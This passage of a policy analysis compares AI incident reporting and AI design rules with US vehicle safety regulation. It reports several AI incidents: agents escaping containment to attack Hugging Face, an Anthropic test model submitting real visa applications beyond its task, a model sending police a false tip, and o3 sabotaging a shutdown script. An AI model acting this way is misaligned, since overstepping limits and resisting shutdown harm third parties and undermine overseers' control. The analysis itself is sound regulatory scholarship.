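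The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which gives the Commission a possible argument. However, the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape fits that definition poorly. The Commission's reading is sensible as policy, since victims of an attack are no better off if the attacker was still a prototype. It also makes the law's application depend on where the model happens to go. OpenAI's agents affected EU customers of Hugging Face, but the same containment failure might not be covered if the only victim were a company in Ohio.

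Even if the Act applies, the Hugging Face attack may not have been a "serious incident" that OpenAI had to report. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta think the attack arguably falls outside it. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), published in Lawfare, concludes that OpenAI did have to report the attack, but that future incidents might not qualify.

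An agent that exposed people's personal records would be more likely to meet the definition, because data protection is a fundamental right in EU law. But most of the reported attacks did not expose such data, so not many would meet the definition on this ground.

OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the attack, so the dispute hasn't left officials uninformed this time. The Commission may also be able to avoid deciding what counts as a serious incident. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which is a separate duty, although the testing exemption could still be an obstacle.

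### The October 2026 directive

An Anthropic test model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it, once in May and 19 times in August. The department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

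Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and reported the visa applications to the State Department on 8 October. The next day, the leaders of the president's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. The task force called the process "not optional" in the statement, which Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Gold (2026) notes in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that this was a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers.

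The task force cited no statute but mentioned the president's general duty to protect national security and a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, apparently the nonbinding accord of September. The directive addressed all AI companies, though that accord could hardly commit those that had not signed it. The statement warned that the government would not tolerate delays but, as Curi and colleagues point out, did not explain what penalties companies would face. It also did not define "incident" or say whether "immediately" meant after the event or after the company noticed it.

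Six days later, the task force held its first official meeting and discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account relayed by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The meeting put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of building the reporting system that companies had already been told to use. It also started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology.

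A company that ignored the directive would probably not be fined without a new law. It might still lose government contracts or goodwill, and the export controls of June 2026 give developers reason to take an informal demand seriously. The directive has some force, but companies can't know how much, and they have no clear procedure for challenging it.

The federal government's technical advice is much more precise. The day after the meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains their central idea, the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. Such an incident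 counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. An outsider tricking the model into misbehaving is a different kind of event.

The visa applications fit this definition well but would be hard to fit into California's. The agencies also want reports of near misses, which NHTSA declined to collect from carmakers. They ask companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, and to reconstruct what the agent did and find the root cause before restarting a system. An investigator would want these records, but companies do not have to keep them.

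Candid reports expose a company to legal risk. A good report shows what failed, what engineers knew and when, and Hoefer notes that this would be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. The problem is especially plain in Washington, because Ferguson both heads the FTC and helps to run the task force. Five days after the directive, the FTC sent the document demands in its existing investigation, and a company deciding how much to write down would surely notice. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an item from the software company Emergent, says that the task force has since urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. If so, officials have recognised the problem, although such advice would not stop private lawsuits.

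The false tip in Philadelphia shows a weakness that the directive shares with the statutes. The model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police learned of the problem in early October. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a deadline that starts at discovery, even one of 24 hours, would have saved a week or two at most. As with Ford's missing crash data, companies would also need a duty to look for problems.

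### How complete the disclosures are

The best evidence on how complete companies' disclosures are mostly predates the new laws. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their data, computing, testing and use. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed many of the questions, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test. The spread between companies is more informative, because it suggests that fuller disclosure is commercially possible and that some companies choose not to provide it.

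A legal duty to report has not yet ensured full disclosure. According to Euractiv, many developers have published only sketchy summaries of their training data in the EU, or none. Some may still have time, since the AI Act gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. Incident reports are even harder to check, because outsiders do not know how many incidents there were. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission's panel of independent experts has warned that many may go unreported.

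A complete report can also be wrong. The Future Society and other groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, complained in an open letter that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. By Uuk's summary, they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. This would address a weakness in self-reporting, since a developer can accurately report that a model passed its tests without mentioning that the tests were easy. A reader would need access to the model to find out.

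An older objection is that disclosure seldom changes what anyone does. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2011) argues that legislators like disclosure because it is cheap and offends few people, while the public rarely reads or uses the results. Restaurant hygiene grades were long a favourite counterexample. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20% after Los Angeles County made restaurants display their grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the data and traced the apparent benefit to a salmonella outbreak that had raised admissions beforehand.

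This objection is weaker for AI than for restaurants. Hardly any customers will read a safety framework, but journalists, researchers and competitors do, and the Midas Project needed only OpenAI's published documents to make its complaint. Reports that go to officials don't need public readers, but they do need officials who can act on them. California's Office of Emergency Services has no power under SB 53 to stop a release or order a safer design. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, by suing for a penalty.

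### Trust but verify

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) made the fullest case for reporting laws. After vetoing SB 1047, an earlier bill with a shutdown requirement, Governor Gavin Newsom convened the expert group that wrote the report. The group accepted that companies' own accounts are not enough and proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would disclose their safety practices and outsiders would have the means to check them. The report supported independent evaluation, legal protection for researchers who look for flaws, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. It cited the tobacco and fossil fuel industries as warnings.

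This is a good answer to the complaint about self-declarations, but SB 53 adopted only part of it. The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for them. It does not require an independent audit. A developer must disclose whether it used outside evaluators, but it can lawfully use none. California therefore relies heavily on whistleblowers to expose false reports, and they can reveal only what someone inside the company has noticed.

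The expert group also warned that incident reports could overwhelm the officials who have to read them. Vague definitions and low thresholds produce many trivial reports, and an agency without enough skilled staff may miss the important ones. NHTSA had this problem before the GM recall. AI could make the problem worse, because a company may run thousands of agents at once and each can overstep its instructions slightly.

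California's narrow definition avoids a flood of reports, but it has also excluded every breakout that has become public. An AI regulator could take a middle course modeled on NHTSA's mix of prompt and monthly crash reports. It could ask for prompt notice when a model attacks an outside system, and collect lesser control incidents and near misses in a regular summary. Officials would then see patterns among the smaller failures without treating each one as an emergency.

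## The record of design rules in vehicles

Incident reports show officials what went wrong, but they don't change the product. NHTSA has been able to require changes to every new car since 1968, when its first Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards took effect. These standards have probably saved more lives than anything else the agency has done. But some took decades to reach new cars, and Congress outlawed one device just over a year after carmakers began installing it.

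### How NHTSA makes a standard

Under the 1966 vehicle-safety statute, a standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and be "stated in objective terms". In practice, the last condition means that two laboratories testing the same car should reach the same result.

NHTSA staff start with crash records, which show how many people a hazard kills, and test possible remedies on real cars. Congress often decides what they work on. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) traces the rule on automatic emergency braking (AEB) to a November 2021 statute. AEB applies the brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted.

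NHTSA then publishes a proposal with the test procedure and an estimate of costs and benefits. The White House budget office reviews major proposals before publication. Anyone may comment, and the agency has to answer significant objections when it issues the final rule.

To estimate benefits, NHTSA multiplies the deaths and injuries from a hazard by the share the remedy should prevent, then converts the result to dollars. It expected the AEB rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, at a cost of about $23 per car. Carmakers estimated thousands of dollars per car for some models. NHTSA had assumed that most cars would need only better software, while the companies expected to add sensors. Outsiders can't easily settle this kind of dispute, because the companies have most of the engineering data.

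A standard normally takes effect between 180 days and a year after NHTSA adopts it, but it can allow longer. NHTSA adopted the AEB rule in May 2024 and gave most carmakers until September 2029. Carmakers certify that their cars meet every standard and can sell them without prior government approval. NHTSA buys a sample of cars to check. European governments approve each type of car before it goes on sale.

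The statute defines a standard in terms of performance, but most standards both require a device and set a performance test. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) requires every new light vehicle to have automatic emergency braking and a forward collision warning. The vehicle must also pass track tests by avoiding contact with a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and detecting pedestrians in daylight and darkness.

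The standard for electronic stability control (ESC), which brakes individual wheels when a car begins to skid, also describes the equipment and then sets a test. While the car travels at 50 mph, a robot turns the steering wheel sharply one way and then the other. One second after the steering ends, the car's rate of rotation must be no more than 35% of its peak. The car must also move at least six feet sideways during the manoeuvre, or five feet for heavier vehicles. Without that requirement, a maker could pass the test by making the car too sluggish to steer around an obstacle.

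### Lives saved

NHTSA's standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, about 40,000 of them in 2019 alone, according to NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*. The agency's statisticians first measure how much each technology reduces risk by comparing the crashes of cars with and without it. If *D* people died in cars that had the technology, and it cuts the risk of death by a fraction *e*, then:

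lives saved = D × e ÷ (1 − e)

If a technology cuts the risk of death by 20%, 1,000 deaths in cars equipped with it imply that 1,250 people would have died without it, so it saved 250 lives. Statisticians remove one technology at a time from the calculation to avoid counting the same life twice. Kahane (2015), in *Lives saved by vehicle safety technologies*, reviewed the evidence for 26 standards and credited seat belts with more than half of the lives saved. Those savings also depended on state laws and campaigns that persuaded people to wear the belts.

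*Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) estimates that the technologies cost $1.05 trillion over the same 52 years and produced $17.3 trillion in benefits, in 2019 dollars. Most of the benefit is the value the study places on longer and healthier lives. The savings from avoided economic losses alone, such as medical bills, lost work and damaged cars, come to $3.7 trillion, still more than three times the cost.

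Makers fitted many of the devices voluntarily, so the rules account for only part of these benefits. Simons and colleagues attribute $10.9 trillion of the benefits and $586 billion of the costs to NHTSA's requirements. The figure of 860,000 deaths appears to include the effect of voluntary fitting as well. The split between required and voluntary fitting is uncertain because nobody can observe what makers would have done without a rule, and because NHTSA is evaluating its own work.

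Other estimates differ widely. Leon Robertson, an injury epidemiologist, calculated that traffic safety measures prevented 5.8 million deaths between 1968 and 2015, as Jensen reported for the news service FairWarning. Robertson included measures such as drunk-driving enforcement and assumed that deaths would otherwise have risen into the hundreds of thousands a year. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that people drive less carefully in safer cars and that this cancels the safety gain. Later studies have mostly found this effect to be much smaller.

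The evidence for ESC is stronger because many models gained it from one year to the next with few other changes. Sivinski (2011), in *Crash Prevention Effectiveness of Light-Vehicle Electronic Stability Control*, compared these models' crashes before and after they gained ESC, using as a control the crash types that ESC should not affect. Cars with ESC were involved in 23% fewer fatal crashes than expected, and light trucks and vans in 20% fewer. Makers had already fitted ESC to 29% of 2006 models and planned to reach 71% by 2011, so the mandate's contribution was to extend it to the rest.

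### The interlock and the airbag

NHTSA's best-known failure was the seat-belt interlock, which did what its designers intended. In the early 1970s, when few Americans wore seat belts, the agency let carmakers meet its crash-protection standard with a device that stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Nearly all 1974 models had one. Robertson observed people wearing belts in 59% of these cars, compared with 28% of 1973 models, which had only a buzzer and a warning light.

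Many owners hated the interlock. A dog or a bag of groceries on the front seat could keep a car from starting. In October 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks and from requiring a belt buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. Congress lifted the buzzer limit only in 2012, when it also told NHTSA to work on rear-seat reminders. NHTSA finished the reminder rule in early 2025 but has since agreed to delay compliance until September 2028 after carmakers asked for more time, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

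Automatic restraints, which protect occupants without any action on their part, took much longer. NHTSA proposed them in 1969, then repeatedly postponed and rewrote the requirement before revoking it in 1981. The Supreme Court found the revocation unlawful in *State Farm* (1983). A new rule phased the restraints in from the 1987 model year, but many carmakers chose automatic seat belts, some of which owners could detach. Congress required front airbags in all new cars from September 1997.

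NHTSA estimates that front airbags had saved about 50,000 lives by 2017, so the delay led to deaths that airbags would have prevented. The test also did harm, because makers needed a powerful airbag to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30 mph crash. Airbags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, many of them children. NHTSA allowed weaker airbags from 1997, and in 2000 it adopted tests with dummies the size of small women and children.

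### From statute to compliance

Even when Congress has ordered a rule, drivers have waited years for the result.

| Requirement | Starting point | Deadline for all new cars from most makers | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESC | Statute, August 2005 | September 2011 | 6 |
| Rear cameras | Statute, February 2008 | May 2018 | 10 |
| AEB | Statute, November 2021 | September 2029, or 2031 under NHTSA's proposal | 8 or 10 |
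| Rear seat-belt reminders | Statute, July 2012 | September 2028 | 16 |
| Front airbags | NHTSA's proposal for automatic restraints, July 1969 | September 1997 | 28 |

Congress ordered the rear-camera rule after a father backed over his two-year-old son, Cameron Gulbransen. NHTSA was supposed to finish it by February 2011, but the Transportation Department postponed it several times, and safety groups sued in 2013. The agency issued the rule in March 2014 and allowed another four years for full compliance. Some of the delay reflected a real difficulty, since NHTSA expected the rule to save only 58 to 69 lives a year and estimated that its measurable costs would exceed its measurable benefits.

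The automatic emergency braking (AEB) rule is still in dispute. Carmakers petitioned NHTSA to reconsider it in June 2024, and that November the agency made only small changes. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation sued in January 2025, three days before President Trump took office. The court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* calls this an extension, but in early December the proposal was still open for comment and the 2029 deadline remained law. The agency also asked for data on whether the requirements are practicable and how often the systems brake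 for no reason, so it may change more than the deadlines.

NHTSA says it wants the delay because the technology has progressed less than it expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a lobby group, called the delay unnecessary and "particularly confounding" while the government is speeding up the introduction of driverless cars that rely on automatic braking. Based on NHTSA's figure of 360 lives saved a year, a two-year delay could lead to around 700 more deaths, though fewer if some makers comply early.

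Most buyers already get some form of automatic emergency braking (AEB) without the mandate. In 2016 twenty carmakers promised NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, that they would fit it to nearly all their vehicles. They met the final target this year, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). A system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in either of two tests, one at 12 mph and one at 25 mph. The promise put basic systems on the road years before the rule could, but it did not require them to work at 60 mph or in the dark. Many current systems perform much better than that, which IIHS credits partly to its own published ratings.

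### The retreat from rules to recalls

In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argue that NHTSA largely gave up on ambitious rules in the mid-1970s and turned to recalls. Congress had created the agency to push car design forward. But judges demanded detailed evidence for each rule, and officials had learned from the interlock that drivers and Congress could turn against them. Recalls were easier to defend because courts were used to dealing with faulty parts and the companies that sold them.

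Mashaw and Harfst thought recalls were a poor replacement for standards. A recall returns a car to the condition its maker intended, while a standard can make every new car safer than that. Many owners also never bring a recalled car in for repair.

One reply is that recalls do more good than their critics allowed. Bae and Benítez-Silva (2011), in *Do Vehicle Recalls Reduce the Number of Accidents?*, found that a 10% increase in a model's recall rate reduced its accidents by about 0.8%, a modest gain. Manufacturers can also now repair software remotely, as Tesla did for about two million cars, so fewer recalls depend on owners bringing their cars in.

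Other critics doubt that courts and procedures hold agencies back as much as the book suggests. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) examined rules across the federal government and found little evidence that procedures generally stop agencies from acting in reasonable time. But its averages include many routine rules, and they don't count a difficult rule that an agency has given up on as a delay.

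NHTSA adopted important standards after 1990, including the one for electronic stability control. But Mashaw and Harfst argued in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017) that the agency's later rules mostly required technology that carmakers were already introducing, and that it often issued them because Congress had ordered it to. The rules on stability control and rear cameras fit that description well. The automatic emergency braking rule fits less well because it demands more than most current systems can do, and NHTSA now wants to postpone it.

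### When mandates have worked

The successful standards addressed a known hazard, required a proven remedy and used a repeatable test. The standard for electronic stability control (ESC) did all three. Crash records showed how many people died after losing control of their cars, ESC had been on the market for about a decade before NHTSA proposed to require it, and a robot could repeat the same manoeuvre on any car.

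The design rules that ran into trouble usually lacked at least one of a well-known hazard, a proven remedy and a representative test. Airbags had little record on the road when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration first tried to require them, and the test it eventually used represented too few of the people who sit in cars. The hazard that automatic emergency braking addresses is well known, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has found that the technology, combined with a collision warning, roughly halves front-to-rear crashes. The dispute is over its use at high speeds and in the dark, where it is less proven.

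The seat belt interlock failed even though it met all three conditions: the hazard was clear, belts save lives, and officials could easily check whether a car would start. It also needed the consent of the people who had to use it every day. Rear cameras met the conditions too, but few enough lives were at stake that officials hesitated over the cost.

This record is biased because NHTSA rarely finishes a rule unless a proven remedy exists. It therefore includes few examples of rules that demanded something makers didn't yet know how to build. The history of airbags suggests that such a rule can eventually save many lives, but with a long fight and some serious mistakes along the way.

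### Standards that assume a driver

NHTSA wrote many of its standards assuming that a person would sit at the wheel. In 2016 it told Google that the agency could treat self-driving software as the "driver" under some of them, but would need a new rule to change others, such as the requirement for a foot-operated brake. In May 2019 it asked for comments on removing such barriers from its crash-avoidance standards, according to NHTSA's *2019 Safety Advancements*. It revised the standards that protect people in a crash in 2022, but did not issue most of the crash-avoidance proposals until 2026.

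Under these proposals, cars without manual controls would no longer need windscreen wipers, defrosters or a display of the selected gear. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* lists other standards the agency intends to revise, including those for mirrors, lighting and electronic stability control (ESC). The ESC test, which worked well for ordinary cars, begins with a robot turning a steering wheel, so it cannot be run as written on a car without one.

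The proposal for brakes shows that a performance test can still make sense after a change of technology has made a required feature unnecessary. NHTSA would drop the requirement for a hand or foot control in cars that no human will ever drive, but would keep the required stopping distances. The main new risk is that the software may not brake at the right moment. As Covington notes, the standard does not address this, which NHTSA treats as a separate question.

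Until the standards change, a company that wants to charge for rides in such a car needs an exemption. The statute lets NHTSA waive standards for up to 2,500 vehicles a year, for two or three years, if the company meets one of four legal grounds and the exemption is in the public interest. Nuro received an exemption for a small delivery vehicle in 2020. GM requested one in 2022 for the Cruise Origin, a robotaxi without a steering wheel, and still had no decision when it stopped work on the vehicle in 2024.

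Zoox, a robotaxi company that Amazon owns, first tried to do without an exemption by certifying that its car met the standards. NHTSA began investigating that claim in 2023. It closed the investigation in August 2025, when it gave Zoox an exemption for demonstrations only and required the company to remove or cover its statements of compliance. Zoox applied for a commercial exemption the same month and got it in late July 2026.

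NHTSA's grant to Zoox waives parts of eight standards, including those for brakes, mirrors and windscreen wipers. The agency issued it on the legal basis that the standards would otherwise block the sale of a car at least as safe overall as one that complies. In return, according to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, Zoox must have trained remote assistants available at all times, keep its cars off the road in bad weather, and report each month on events such as lane departures and traffic citations. NHTSA can change or suspend the grant, and can order the whole fleet to stop if it finds an imminent danger.

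Zoox got an exemption from some design rules by accepting broader duties to provide information and continued supervision. This is a sensible exchange when officials don't yet know what to require. NHTSA intends to use the data to write a national standard. But exemptions limited to 2,500 cars a year can't serve a large industry.

No federal standard yet covers automated driving itself. In July 2026 Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles because they might not detect heavy smoke, a fault that no existing standard tests for. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, expects the first federal standards for automated driving by the end of the Trump administration in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026). But the $5 million research programme meant to inform those standards began only in the summer of 2026 and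 will take three years, so it would finish after that date. In June 2026 a United Nations body approved an international regulation for automated driving with American support, but NHTSA would have to complete its own rulemaking before the regulation could bind carmakers in the United States.

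## Design requirements for AI systems

Legislators writing rules for AI rarely have a known hazard, a proven remedy and a repeatable test to work from. The table shows that their requirements vary widely in how closely they dictate design.

| Requirement | Example | What the law fixes | What the developer decides | How officials can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad quality | The EU's high-risk rules | Qualities such as accuracy and human oversight | The level and the method, unless a standard sets them | Documents and tests, once experts agree on what to measure |
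| Specific function | Full shutdown in SB 1047 | The ability to stop a model | The mechanism | A drill |
| Product feature | Chatbot reminders, content labels | Often the timing, wording or size | The software behind it | Using the product |
| Prohibition | The EU's nudification ban | An output that a system must not readily produce | The safeguards | Trying to produce it |

### The EU's high-risk rules

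The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly because of their use, for example in screening job applicants, scoring credit or running critical infrastructure. The rules for high-risk systems therefore cover a hiring tool that a company builds on a frontier model, but they do not cover the model itself just because it is powerful.

The Act's design rules vary in precision. The logging rule is fairly concrete. The system must record events automatically, and the developer must keep the logs for at least six months. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Accuracy and robustness need only reach an "appropriate" level, and the Act sets no error rate, whether the system ranks job applications or helps a doctor find tumours.

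An official can easily check that an AI system has a stop button, but it is harder to know whether the person overseeing the system will notice a mistake. The legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded in 2022 that people mostly cannot do what such policies expect. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, which most high-risk uses involve. The Act tells developers to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, but nobody has a dependable way to remove it.

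### Why the standards came late

The EU planned to fill in the details with technical standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write them. Their joint committee drafts each standard and consults national members. Once the bodies publish it, the Commission checks that it reflects the law and lists it in the EU's Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this process. A company that follows a listed standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the corresponding duty unless they can show otherwise.

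Companies may ignore the standards, but then they have to justify their own reading of words like "appropriate". *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), based on interviews with 23 organisations that develop AI, calls the standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance. They matter even more because developers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance, much as American carmakers do.

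The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. Adam Leon Smith's newsletter attributes the delay to the work's complexity, the standards bodies' limited resources and the need for consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. The Act also has requirements that no existing international standard covers. Earlier AI standards mostly helped companies manage risks to themselves, while the Act addresses risks to other people's health, safety and rights.

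In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the bodies aimed to have the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. They also allowed a draft to skip the final vote if members had approved it at the consultation stage. Skipping the vote saves time but weakens the consensus that is supposed to give a standard its authority. Critics were already worried about industry's influence on the committee.

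The duties were due to begin in August 2026, before companies could have used the standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment to the Act, therefore moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment states that late standards and the slow creation of national authorities would have raised costs too much to justify keeping the original date.

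The Commission first proposed tying the start date to when the standards became available, with a final deadline in case they never did. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the standards may not be ready by then, and the EU could face the same choice again.

A company that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline can also generally keep selling that type and model without meeting the new rules, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This exemption gives companies a reason to launch early. It may also discourage safety improvements large enough to count as a significant design change, although AI companies update their software so often that many will lose the exemption anyway.

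### The shutdown requirement in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to build "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before they started training a covered model. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model itself and any derivatives the developer controlled, such as fine-tuned copies.

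The bill would also have required the developer to state in its safety protocol the conditions under which it would use the shutdown, and to consider whether stopping the model could disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters would have had a similar duty to be able to cut off a customer's training runs and models. The bill did not specify how to build the shutdown mechanism.

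Critics objected most strongly to the bill's effect on open-weight models. Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer cannot switch off the copy. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that the bill would "shackle open-source development" because other companies would hesitate to build on a model that might stop working (recounted in Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

The bill's wording gave critics some reason for concern. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would "not contain an immutable kill switch". But the definition it summarised exempted only derivatives outside the developer's control from the shutdown duty, not copies of the original model. The final text exempted both, which answered the objection about downloaded copies but also meant that the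 shutdown would not reach the copies that are hardest to recall. A business that rented access to a model on the developer's own servers could still have lost that access.

Fine-tuning raised a harder problem. The original developer had to take reasonable care that modified versions of its model would not cause catastrophic harm, unless someone else had used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to modify it, nearly a third of the computing power needed to train the smallest covered model. The committee's analysis expressed doubt that anyone could guarantee safety across such a wide range of modifications. It cited a leaked estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's advice that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after roughly 200,000 tokens. On those figures, a user could begin to change GPT-4's behaviour with about one 65-millionth of the amount of text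 used to train it.

Some opponents went further and said developers would have to prove that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* replies that the bill then required "reasonable assurance" and explicitly did not demand certainty. The final version required only reasonable care. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how they were used, and might give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. His veto did not settle whether a shutdown requirement is a good idea.

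Building a shutdown switch for a model on the developer's own servers is not especially difficult, since staff can cut the power or revoke access. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it did. But the script ran on the computer the model was controlling, and a switch outside the model's reach would not depend on its cooperation.

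The switch also helps only after someone notices a problem. Without better monitoring, it would have made little difference to the false tip in Philadelphia, which Anthropic took about two months to detect.

### Reminders and safeguards in companion chatbots

SB 243, the companion chatbot law that California passed in October 2025, requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is a machine if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. For users it knows to be minors, the operator must by default give a reminder at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person and should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

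The operator must also have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and refer at-risk users to crisis services. The law took effect in January 2026. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement doesn't depend entirely on a government agency.

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the law's effects. The closest large study of such a reminder may be Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths's 2015 study of online slot machine players, who saw a message after 1,000 consecutive games. A simple message led 0.67% of them to stop at once, and one that added advice and comparisons with other players led 1.39% to do so. Teenagers talking to a chatbot may respond differently, but these results are not encouraging for a pop-up every three hours.

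The reminder that the chatbot is not human has critics too. The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that many users already know this, and that some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human. Reminding an isolated person that their companion isn't real might make them feel worse. This is an argument rather than a measured effect, but the legislature had no better evidence that the reminders help.

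The suicide protocol could be much more valuable. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its updated model behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose both the conversations and the criteria. It had also acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, where a vulnerable user may need them most.

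SB 243 does not set a required success rate. From July 2027, operators must report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year, but a higher count could mean either that the software recognises distress better or that more users are distressed. As with NHTSA's crash counts, officials would need to know how many cases the company missed.

### Labels on AI-generated content

Labelling rules often set the most detailed design requirements. Since September 2025, China has required visible labels on much AI-generated text, audio, images and video, and hidden marks in the file's metadata that identify the service that generated it. The accompanying technical standard requires the text of an image label to be at least 5% of the height of the image's shorter side, and a label at the start of a video to stay on screen for at least two seconds. Platforms have to check for the hidden marks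 and add their own warnings. Users can ask for a copy without the visible label if they accept responsibility for it, and the service must keep a record for six months.

California's AI Transparency Act, which applies to image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users, relies more on hidden marks than visible labels. The developer must embed its name, the system's name and the time of creation in the content, and provide a free tool for detecting content its system made. It only has to let users choose to add a visible label. Legislators postponed the law from January to August 2026 and gave large platforms until 2027 to show people the information in the marks.

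The EU now requires machine-readable marks as well. Developers whose systems were already on the market in August 2026 had until 2 December to add them, and can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover if they did not (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

A hidden mark can be a note in the file's metadata or a watermark, which is a faint pattern in the content itself. Metadata is easy to read, but a screenshot doesn't preserve it. A watermark usually survives copying and mild editing, but it may not survive a deliberate attack. Kassis and Hengartner showed in 2025 that their software could reduce detection to 43% even for the most resistant image watermark they tested.

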